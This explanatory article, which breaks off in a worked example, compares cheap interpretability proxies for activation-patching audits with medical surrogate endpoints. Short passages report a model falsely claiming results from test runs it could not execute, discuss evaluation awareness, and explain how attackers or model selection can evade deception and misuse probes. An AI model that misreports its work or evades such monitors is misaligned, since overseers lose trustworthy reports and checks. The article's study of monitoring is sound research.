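# Cheap learned proxies for expensive interpretability audits, and when they can be trusted

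## What the audits, the proxies and the gates are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. For a large language model, a program that predicts text piece by piece, researchers mainly want to know which internal parts produce a given answer and whether the answer would change if those parts worked differently. They can test any one part by interfering with it and observing the output, but a model has thousands or millions of parts, and each test requires another run of the model. So they often use something faster, such as an estimate from calculus, a second model trained to describe the first, or a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. The slow examination is called the audit, the fast substitute is a proxy, and the quantity it stands in for is the proxy's target.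 An older medical term for such a substitute is "surrogate endpoint", a laboratory value that researchers measure in a trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients.

AI companies already use such proxies on released models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes small classifiers that Google DeepMind runs inside its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the models, includes an analysis of their internals. The practical question is whether companies can use a proxy's score to approve a request, a model or a change without the full audit.

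### Activations, heads and the output score

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, with each layer computing new vectors from the previous ones. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one position in the text.

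Each layer contains attention heads and a block of neurons called a feed-forward module or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", for example, a head at the last word can retrieve what earlier layers computed at "Colosseum". The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

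Experiments usually track one number, the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", that is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Each extra unit multiplies the odds of "Paris" over "Rome" by about 2.7. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this measure over the alternatives they tried, partly because it also reveals components that make the right answer less likely.

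### One patching experiment

The standard audit of a single component is activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

The experimenter first runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and records the output score, "Paris" minus "Rome", which should be well below zero. The experimenter then patches one component, such as an attention head, by running the Colosseum prompt again and overwriting that head's activation with the one saved from the Louvre run. All later layers recompute from the altered value. The change in the output score is the head's causal effect for this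 pair of prompts. The experimenter then removes the patch and repeats the process for the next head.

Suppose the score is −6 on the Colosseum prompt and +6 on the Louvre prompt. If patching a head only raises the score to −5.9, that head plays almost no part in recalling the city. If the patch raises it to +3, it has moved the model three quarters of the way from Rome to Paris. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, report a real case from a network that classifies sounds. They ran the network on a recording of rain and patched in one feed-forward activation from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching any one of the first three feed-forward modules was enough to change it.

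A patching experiment finds only the components that respond to the difference between its two prompts, so it misses the machinery they share. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark, while swapping the English prompt for its Italian translation would locate those that track the language. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn that a patching result does not describe behaviour outside the prompts tested.

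The direction of the patch also matters. The clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. If the model needs two heads to answer correctly, restoring only one doesn't restore the answer, although corrupting either one harms it. If either head is enough, corrupting only one has no effect. Real models have this kind of redundancy. When certain heads are disabled, others take over, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. A head normally responsible for the whole effect would then appear responsible for only 30% of it. The audit's results therefore depend on how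 the patch is done and can understate a head's role, and a proxy that predicted those results perfectly would have the same limitations.

### The price of the full audit

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat activation patching as the gold standard and its cost as prohibitive at scale. The arithmetic is short. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that is small by current standards, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads. Patching every head on 100 prompts takes

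1,024 × 100 = 102,400 patched runs,

plus 200 ordinary runs to save the activations and record the unpatched scores. A gradient estimate needs two forward passes (ordinary runs from prompt to output) and one backward pass per pair of prompts, which makes 300 passes for the whole job. Even if one counts a backward pass as two forward ones, the saving is more than 250-fold.

The difference in compute grows as the components get finer. The same model has 14,336 neurons in each layer's feed-forward block, or 458,752 in total. Patching them one at a time on the same prompts would take about 46 million runs, while the gradient estimate would still take 300 passes. Zhang and Wang note that, in practice, researchers survey the whole model with the gradient estimate and intervene directly on only a short list of components. If the estimate wrongly scores an important component near zero, that component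 is left off the list.

### Three kinds of proxy

Gradient estimates are computed from the model under study and require no training. A gradient is the rate at which the output score changes as an activation changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every component. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching* as a linear approximation to activation patching, multiplies the gradient by the full change in activation that a patch would make. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same approximation to the connections between components in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. The method assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, so it is inaccurate where the response is nonlinear.

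Trained explainers are models that learn to predict or describe what another model's internals do. Some learn from recorded results of interventions, and others from a more indirect signal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the second kind, built at Anthropic. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a passage of English, and a second copy turns the passage back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction without directly testing whether the English is true, so a passage can help reconstruct the activation and still contain a false sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nonetheless found that the explanations became more informative as training went on, and they confirmed their main case studies by independent methods.

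A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property such as deception or a harmful request. Its builders collect example prompts with yes-or-no labels, run the model on them, and save the activations from one layer, often near the middle. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, averages the result over the tokens, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels. Running a trained probe adds almost no computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway to answer.

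Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes the use of a trained natural-language explainer in assessing a released model. An investigator program built on Claude read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning and used the explainer to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one transcript, the model reported that one version of a game-playing strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no means of running code. The explainer's text for those tokens described an invented experiment. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns pointed to significant misalignment, so the explainer's readings supported a favourable verdict on the model as well as exposing individual faults.

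### What a proxy stands in for

A proxy can be built to predict a measured causal effect, a label, or later behaviour or harm, and a proxy that predicts one of these well may predict the others badly. Suppose a user asks a model for help with breaking into a company's network. A patching experiment could measure which heads cause the model to comply. A security expert or another language model could read the request and label it malicious or legitimate. Some weeks later, the company could be checked for an intrusion. A penetration tester's request can look just like a criminal's, so a proxy that predicts the label well may still be bad at predicting intrusions.

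Gradient estimates approximate the causal effect of a patch, so anyone who doubts an estimate can make the patch and compare. Most probes predict labels instead. Researchers train and test them on separate sets of labelled examples, and most probes have never been compared with a causal audit. A good test result shows that the activations contain information that separates the two classes, but not whether the model uses that information. Cirillo and colleagues likewise say that techniques that observe activations, including probes, generate hypotheses about what drives behaviour, and that interventions test those hypotheses.

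How much the causal claim matters depends on the decision. A filter for malicious requests can work well on a signal that the model ignores, as long as the signal keeps tracking them. Someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users, or whether it would stop if a certain internal state were absent, needs the causal claim.

The two are easy to confuse, as a figure from Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrates. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed test transcripts, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the interpretability readings tied this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026),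 a forum post that quotes these results, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because the scores are a judge's labels even though the scale is worded in causal terms.

### Gates and their two errors

A gate is a rule that lets a request, a model or a change through, blocks it, or sends it for closer examination, depending on a score. The simplest gate has one threshold. Kramár and colleagues also use a gate with two thresholds. A request with a low probe score passes, one with a high score counts as an attack, and anything in between goes to a larger language model to be checked.

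A gate can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because harmful requests are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still make a poor gate. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a gate has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it flags are harmful.

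Setting the threshold requires judging which error is worse. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. The action taken after a gate fires also has drawbacks. Some of these classifiers pass the conversation to a less capable model, which behaved slightly worse on several measures of alignment in Anthropic's tests. Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because nobody examines what the gate let through. The direct way to find them is an audit sample, a random share of cases that get the full audit regardless of the proxy's output.

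### Proxy error, distribution shift and optimization pressure

Proxy error is the mismatch between a proxy and its target that can occur even on familiar material. For a gradient estimate, it is the measured effect minus the estimated one. For a probe, it is the rate of wrong decisions on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Anyone who can run some full audits can measure it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a proxy and the data the proxy is later applied to. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to very long ones, which is a serious problem for a product whose users paste in whole documents. The model can also change. All the activations in Anthropic's September analysis came from an early snapshot of the model, so the findings apply to the released version only to the extent that later training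 left the relevant internals unchanged.

Optimization pressure is any process, such as training or selection, that favours whatever scores well on the proxy. An attacker applies it deliberately by rewording a request until the gate lets it through. A developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest deception score also applies it, perhaps without meaning to, and may end up with the version whose deception the probe is worst at detecting. Error rates measured before anyone had a reason to evade the probe are a poor guide to its error rates in either case. Kramár and colleagues report that the improvements that helped their own probes with long prompts did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

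## Heart-rhythm drugs and how medicine validates surrogate endpoints

Doctors and drug regulators had to choose between fast and slow measurements decades before AI companies did. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a late-1980s study of drugs that prevent irregular heartbeats, documented their best-known failure.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the reasoning of the time, which was that preventing these beats should prevent deaths, because they can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping. Alonso and Molenberghs (2008), in *Surrogate end points*, report an almost fourfold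 higher rate of death from cardiac complications in patients with arrhythmia. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed arrhythmias effectively, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for that reason, before anyone had shown that patients who took them lived longer.

The trial's investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried the drugs while wearing a portable heart monitor, and only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed entered the main trial. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the first 2,309 recruits (75%) qualified. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to the active drug or a placebo. The proxy had therefore already improved in every patient compared, which gave the theory its best chance of success.

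They stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, after an average follow-up of ten months. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
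| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Non-fatal fainting, heart failure, angina and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the danger. A doctor who followed only treated patients would have seen extra heartbeats become less frequent, along with ordinary side effects and some deaths, which are expected after a heart attack. The harm became clear only through comparison with a placebo group, and the investigators could not explain its mechanism.

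Doctors may since have applied the trial's result too broadly and become too cautious. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they came to avoid flecainide in many heart conditions that the trial did not cover. The investigators enrolled only patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and they wrote in 1989 that they did not know whether the findings applied to anyone else.

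### A surrogate that held up

Cancer researchers have a surrogate with a much better record. Patients with early HER2-positive breast cancer, whose cancer cells carry too much of a growth receptor called HER2, often take a drug against that receptor after surgery. The outcome that matters is overall survival, and the surrogate is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies.

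*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports an analysis of disease-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in eight randomised trials with 21,480 patients. The two measures had a correlation of 0.90 in individual patients. More importantly, differences in treatments' effects on disease-free survival accounted for 85% of the differences in their effects on overall survival (95% confidence interval 67% to 100%). The surrogate also saves years of waiting, because it takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

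The 85% somewhat overstates the agreement because it leaves out one outlying trial. Some of the agreement is also built in, because a death counts as an event in both measures. Even so, the analysis compares treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on survival, and the FDA had no such comparison when it approved the heart drugs.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a valid surrogate in 1989. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write it with three variables. Z is the treatment (0 for placebo, 1 for the drug), S is the surrogate and T is the true endpoint. The expression f(T | Z) means the probability distribution of T among patients who received treatment Z. S is a surrogate for T if

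f(S | Z) = f(S) ⇔ f(T | Z) = f(T).

In words, the treatment has no effect on the surrogate exactly when it has no effect on the true endpoint. The definition always concerns a particular treatment, so a surrogate that is valid for one drug may be invalid for another. Prentice proposed four conditions for checking it:

- f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects the true endpoint.
- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
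- f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate carries information about the true endpoint.
- f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): once a patient's surrogate value is known, the treatment adds no information about the true endpoint.

The last of these, which one might call the capture condition, does most of the work. It requires the whole effect of the treatment to show up in the surrogate. To see why it matters, write the distribution of the true endpoint as an average over surrogate values:

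f(T | Z) = ∫ f(T | S, Z) f(S | Z) dS.

Under the capture condition, the first factor inside the integral does not depend on the treatment. If the treatment also leaves the surrogate unchanged, the second factor does not depend on the treatment either, so the treatment cannot affect T.

The heart-rhythm drugs violated the capture condition. If they had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, and fewer extra beats meant lower risk, deaths should have fallen. Deaths rose, so the drugs must have also affected survival in some other way.

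A surrogate can mislead even when it meets every condition except that the treatment affects the true endpoint. Buyse and Molenberghs construct an example with 500 patients in each group and three surrogate levels, which carry a 20%, 50% and 80% risk of a bad outcome whether or not a patient takes the drug. On placebo, 50 patients are at the low level, 300 at the middle level and 150 at the high level. On the drug, 150 are at the low level, 100 at the middle level and 250 at the high level. The drug changes the surrogate drastically, yet 280 patients in each group have a bad outcome, because the extra patients at the low level offset the extra patients at the high level. This cancellation cannot happen with a surrogate that has only two levels. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* warns more generally that, even under Prentice's criterion, a significant effect on the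 surrogate does not establish an effect on the true endpoint.

The capture condition is also impossible to prove from data, because a researcher would have to show that the treatment has exactly zero remaining effect after adjustment for the surrogate. A statistical test may find no significant remaining effect only because the trial had too few patients.

### The proportion of the effect explained

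In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested estimating how much of the effect the surrogate captures, in place of a yes-or-no test. Let β be the treatment's effect on the true endpoint and β_S the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

PE = (β − β_S) / β.

A PE of 1 means that the surrogate captures the whole effect, and 0 means that it captures none.

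Buyse and Molenberghs tried this on a trial of interferon-α for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The drug turned out to harm patients. The true endpoint was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the surrogate was the loss of at least two lines after six months. The two were closely associated, with 68 of the 85 patients who had lost at least two lines at six months losing at least three by the end of the year, compared with 18 of the other 105. The drug affected both measures almost equally, roughly doubling the odds of each loss.

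The proportion explained (PE) was only 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35, so the surrogate might have explained none of the effect or all of it. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would have narrowed to between 0.22 and 0.75. The imprecision is hard to avoid because β, the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, is in the denominator. A precise PE therefore requires a precise estimate of β, which would leave little need for a surrogate.

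PE also mixes two different properties. Buyse and Molenberghs separate them into the relative effect, RE = β / α, where α is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and the association between surrogate and true endpoint among patients on the same treatment. When both endpoints are continuous and standardised, that association is a correlation ρ, and

PE = ρ / RE.

Suppose the surrogate predicts every patient's outcome perfectly within each treatment group (ρ = 1), and the treatment's effect on the outcome is half its effect on the surrogate. The formula then gives a "proportion" of 200%.

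### Individual-level and trial-level association

Splitting PE in two helps, but a single trial gives only one value of RE, so researchers who use it to predict the next drug's effect must assume that the ratio will stay the same. In the late 1990s and 2000, two groups of statisticians (Daniels and Hughes, then Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues) turned to collections of trials, where they could check how consistent the relation is across trials.

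In the simplest version, for patient j in trial i,

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij

The μ terms are the averages in the placebo group, α_i and β_i are the treatment's effects in trial i, and the ε terms are what remains of each patient's result. The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between ε_Sij and ε_Tij, and measures how well a patient's surrogate value predicts that patient's outcome, given the treatment. The trial-level R² is the squared correlation between α_i and β_i across trials, and measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Both range from 0 to 1. As Alonso and Molenberghs point out, a doctor with one patient's tumour scan mainly needs individual-level association, while someone testing a new drug needs trial-level association.

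A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting how well a treatment works. Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery, and pathologists then examine the removed tissue. If they find no remaining invasive cancer, the patient has had a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who had such a response suffered relapses and other serious events at 0.44 times the rate of those who did not. But Buyse and colleagues report that the trial-level R², which measures how well a treatment's effect on complete response predicts its effect on these events, was only 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25. Knowing that a new drug produces more complete responses is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will prevent relapses.

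The same problem applies to probes. If a deception probe separates honest transcripts from deceptive ones, its score is associated with deception at the individual level. A developer who retrains the model and sees the probe's score fall needs to know whether deception fell too, which is a trial-level question. To answer it, the developer would need measurements of both the probe's score and actual deception before and after each of several past changes to models. More labelled transcripts from the original model would not answer it.

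A strong trial-level association can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers use progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. Ten older trials gave a trial-level R² of 0.98, but a later analysis of 22 trials gave 0.46 for the same surrogate. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the older patients had only one family of drugs available after their cancer progressed, whereas later patients had more effective options, so what happened after progression had more influence on how long they lived.

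### The surrogate threshold effect

The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true endpoint with a chosen level of confidence, usually 95%. Researchers can use it to judge whether an effect on the surrogate is large enough to act on, which they cannot do with R².

To find the threshold, statisticians plot each past trial's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the true endpoint on the vertical axis, then fit a line through the points. Around the line, they draw a band that should contain 95% of new trials. The threshold is the surrogate effect at which the lower edge of the band crosses zero.

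Suppose, in an invented example, that past cancer drugs reduced the death rate by 0.8 times as much as they reduced the relapse rate, and that 95% of new trials should fall within 12 percentage points of this line. A new drug that cuts relapses by 10% has a predicted cut in deaths of 8%, but the plausible range runs from a 20% cut to a 4% increase. The lower edge reaches zero when

0.8x − 12 = 0, so x = 15.

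The drug must therefore cut relapses by more than 15% before the surrogate supports a claim that the drug saves lives. If the past trials were more scattered and the margin were 40 points, the threshold would be 50%, which few drugs could reach. In practice, the margin also widens when there are few past trials or when the new effect lies outside their range. The new trial's estimate is also uncertain, so a careful analyst asks for its whole confidence interval to lie beyond the threshold.

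A regulator can use the threshold from a validation study to announce in advance how large an improvement in the surrogate will suffice for approval. Researchers have proposed a closed-form release gate for AI systems that also relies on past paired measurements. All such rules depend on the new case resembling the old ones.

### How a better surrogate can accompany a worse outcome

Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. An example with invented numbers for a heart drug, with 1,000 patients in each group, shows how easily this happens.

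| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 500 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 40 (8%) | 40 (20%) |
| Patients without frequent extra beats | 500 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 10 (2%) | 40 (5%) |
| All deaths | 50 | 80 |

The drug cuts the share of patients with frequent extra beats from 50% to 20%. In both the treated and placebo groups, patients with frequent extra beats are four times as likely to die as the others. A researcher who applied the placebo group's death rates to the treated patients would predict 32 deaths, 16 among those with frequent extra beats and 16 among the rest, which is over a third fewer than in the placebo group. But 80 treated patients die, because the drug multiplies everyone's risk by 2.5 through some other effect on the body.

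A stronger correlation would not prevent this. Buyse and colleagues quote the statisticians Fleming and DeMets on this point: "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Suppose a patient's damage equals the level of some blood marker in the placebo group and twice that level in the drug group. The correlation is perfect within each group, but if the drug lowers the average marker from 10 to 7, average damage still rises from 10 to 14.

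The drug in the table affects the outcome directly, bypassing the surrogate. Hormone replacement therapy after menopause seems to have failed in this way. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists it among the well-known failures because it improved patients' blood lipids but increased heart attacks. Statins also lower cholesterol, and they do prevent heart attacks. Cholesterol was a bad guide to the effect of hormone therapy, presumably because the hormones also affected the heart by a separate route, such as blood clotting.

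Confounding can make a surrogate look useful even when it has no influence on the outcome. Patients with less aggressive cancer tend to have better surrogate results and survive longer, so the two are correlated. But a drug can improve the surrogate without making the cancer less aggressive, so survival need not improve. Randomising patients to treatments does not remove this problem, because it does not randomise their surrogate results.

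A treatment may also change the surrogate in the wrong patients. Some adenomas (growths in the bowel) can turn into cancer, and others never will. A drug that removes only the harmless kind lowers the total count without preventing any cancers. If it also makes the remaining growths more dangerous, cancers increase even though the count falls.

A surrogate can also fail to predict survival because doctors act on it, and Buyse and colleagues consider this arguably the most important reason. A breast cancer patient whose tumour has not disappeared by the time of surgery may get more aggressive treatment afterwards. If that treatment works, a drug that produces fewer complete responses may end up with the same survival as one that produces more. The relation between the surrogate and survival then disappears, even if the surrogate lies on the causal path. The same would happen with a misuse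 probe whose high scores trigger human review. If reviewers stop most attacks, later records of harm will make the high scores look like false alarms.

### What regulators accept

The FDA distinguishes between validated surrogates and surrogates that are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval in place of the audit, which here is a trial that measures the benefit to patients directly. A reasonably likely one can support accelerated approval, which the agency created in 1992 for serious conditions that lack good treatments. The company may then sell the drug but must still do the audit, by running a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit.

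Surrogates are a normal part of this system. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Using Information-Theoretic Measure of Association* cites a count in which 55 of 83 US cancer drug approvals between 2009 and 2014 relied on at least one. Li and Wei (2026), in *SurroPilot*, count 31 cancer drugs and nine drugs for other conditions whose accelerated approval the FDA has withdrawn. Of the cancer drug withdrawals, 25 have come since 2020. Between 2023 and 2025 the agency issued draft guidance that tightened the rules, including an expectation that the confirmatory trial be under way when the drug is approved. The withdrawals show that confirmatory trials can catch mistakes, though only after patients have taken the drugs. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of drugs that passed.

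Critics object that regulators and researchers often accept surrogates without trial-level evidence. The FDA treats pathological complete response as reasonably likely to predict long-term benefit, despite the R² of 0.03. Defenders point out that the analysis included only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments in patients with different types of tumour. Some also argue that the strong association in individual patients is enough. Buyse and colleagues are right to reject that argument regardless of the analysis's flaws, since an association in individual patients cannot show how a drug's effect on the surrogate will change survival. They do consider the FDA's position clinically tenable, because doctors can use a patient's response to choose further treatment. The agency also requires long-term results before it grants full approval.

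The opposing concern is that patients die while researchers wait. In HER2-positive breast cancer, waiting for deaths instead of relapses takes about seven years longer. During the AIDS epidemic, pressure for quick access to drugs led researchers to use counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, in place of survival. The counts were useful for tracking the disease but of limited value for judging treatments.

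The dispute over early approval depends on how many of the drugs that pass on the surrogate are harmful. As a rough calculation, suppose 10,000 people a year could take a new drug. If it prevents 30 deaths per 1,000 patients, each year of delay leads to 300 deaths that the drug would have prevented. If it is as harmful as encainide and flecainide were, each year of early use causes about 480 deaths. If every drug is one of these two kinds, early approval saves lives overall as long as fewer than about 38% of the drugs that pass are harmful. A trial-level analysis helps to estimate that percentage, and a quick confirmatory trial reduces the number of deaths when a harmful drug is approved.

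Regulators can also reject a good surrogate by mistake. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, a 2026 simulation study of cancer screening, assumed that a reduction in advanced cancers was a valid surrogate for a reduction in deaths. The simulated trials detected the effect on advanced cancers 76% of the time and the effect on deaths only 37% of the time, because deaths are rarer. Many trials would therefore show a significant reduction in advanced cancers but not in deaths, even though the surrogate is valid. A single trial with this pattern cannot show whether the surrogate is valid, though critics have concluded from one, a British trial of ovarian cancer screening, that it is not.

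### AI predictions as surrogate outcomes

Researchers have begun to use the output of AI models as surrogate endpoints. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers train the model on untreated patients whose later health is on record, then apply it to treated patients, using one ECG from before the treatment and one from after.

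If the two recordings are two years apart, the model predicts seven years ahead from the first and five years ahead from the second, so that both predictions refer to the same date. The first estimates what would have happened without treatment, and the second what will happen with it. The average difference between them is the estimated effect:

effect = average of [μ(X_post, t_end − t_post) − μ(X_pre, t_end − t_pre)],

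where X is the ECG, t_end is the date of the outcome and μ(X, t) is the model's prediction t years ahead. Nobody has to wait for the treated patients to fall ill.

Researchers can test some of the method's assumptions by checking whether the treated patients' ECGs resemble those in the training data and whether adding an older ECG improves the predictions. The crucial assumption is that once the ECG after treatment is known, knowing that the patient received the treatment adds no information about later heart failure. Researchers cannot test this without real outcomes. It is Prentice's capture condition, with a neural network in place of a laboratory value. An antiarrhythmic drug could violate it just as encainide did. A model that had learned from untreated patients to associate extra beats with danger might rate the treated patients as safer while more of them died. Higher accuracy on untreated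 patients would not reveal the error. Where the assumptions are doubtful, Dean and colleagues use a small number of observed outcomes to correct the estimate.

The risk is much smaller when the AI only automates an existing measurement. The FDA has accepted AIM-MASH, an AI tool that assesses liver tissue, for use in trials of treatments for a fatty liver disease. If the tool accurately reproduces a pathologist's reading, it can replace that reading, but this doesn't establish whether the reading predicts liver failure or death.

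Other researchers use machine learning to construct a surrogate from many measurements, usually by training a model to predict the outcome from everything measured after treatment. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, explain that this can fail because the model may rely on measurements that share a cause with the outcome but play no part in the treatment's effect. Checking that the treatment's average effect on the surrogate equals its average effect on the outcome in a past trial is too weak a test, because under mild assumptions one can rescale any single measurement that the treatment changes to make the two equal. A marker that fell by 4 units in a trial where the drug prevented 2 deaths per 100 patients would match exactly after division by 2, even if it had nothing to do with survival.

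Margueritte and colleagues instead choose the surrogate whose effects best match the effects on the outcome across different kinds of patients. If X describes a patient before treatment, τ_Y(X) is the treatment's expected effect on the outcome for such patients, and τ_f(X) is its expected effect on a candidate surrogate f, they minimise

average of [τ_Y(X) − τ_f(X)]².

A rescaled but irrelevant marker will usually fail this test, because the drug's effect on it would have to be large in the same patients whose lives the drug saves. In simulations and in data from a real experiment, one version of their method predicted treatment effects better than established methods did. It still cannot find an ideal surrogate when the treatment also affects the outcome through a route that none of the measurements capture.

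## Attribution patching as an estimate of activation patching

Interpretability researchers can check an attribution-patching score with one more run of the model, whereas doctors may wait years to learn whether a surrogate endpoint predicted a drug's effect. Researchers have therefore been able to measure the error in attribution patching's linear approximation for individual components.

### The first-order estimate

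Write a for the activation of one component, such as an attention head, and M(a) for the output score it leads to while the prompt and everything else stay the same. A patch changes a to a + δ, where δ is the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts. Activation patching measures the true effect:

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Taylor's theorem expands a smooth function around a point:

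M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, which lists the slope of the score for each number in the activation. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each slope changes. The remainder Φ(δ) covers everything else. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term,

G = ∇M(a)·δ,

so its error is

E = Δ − G = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

If δ doubles, G doubles, but the curvature term ½ δᵀHδ quadruples, and for small shifts the remainder grows about eightfold. Attribution patching is therefore riskier for large patches. The experimenter has little control over patch size, because the two prompts determine δ.

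### A worked example

Suppose the activation is a single number and M(a) = tanh(a), an S-shaped function that is steep near zero and flattens as it approaches 1. The activation starts at a = 2, and the patch shifts it by −2, to zero. Since tanh(2) = 0.964 and tanh(0) = 0, the true effect is −0.964.

At a = 2 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0707. The gradient estimate is 0.0707 × (−2) = −0.141, about a seventh of the true effect. The second derivative at 2 is −0.136, so adding the curvature term, ½ × (−0.136) × (−2)² = −0.272, gives a second-order estimate of −0.414. This is closer but still less than half of the true effect, because the curvature at a = 2 is a poor guide to how steep the curve becomes as a falls to 0.

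Taking the shift in smaller steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at each one reduces the error. The step from 2 to 1 gives −0.139. At a = 1 the slope is 0.420 and the second derivative is −0.640, so the step from 1 to 0 gives −0.420 − 0.320 = −0.740. The two-step estimate is the sum, −0.879, and a five-step estimate would be −0.962.

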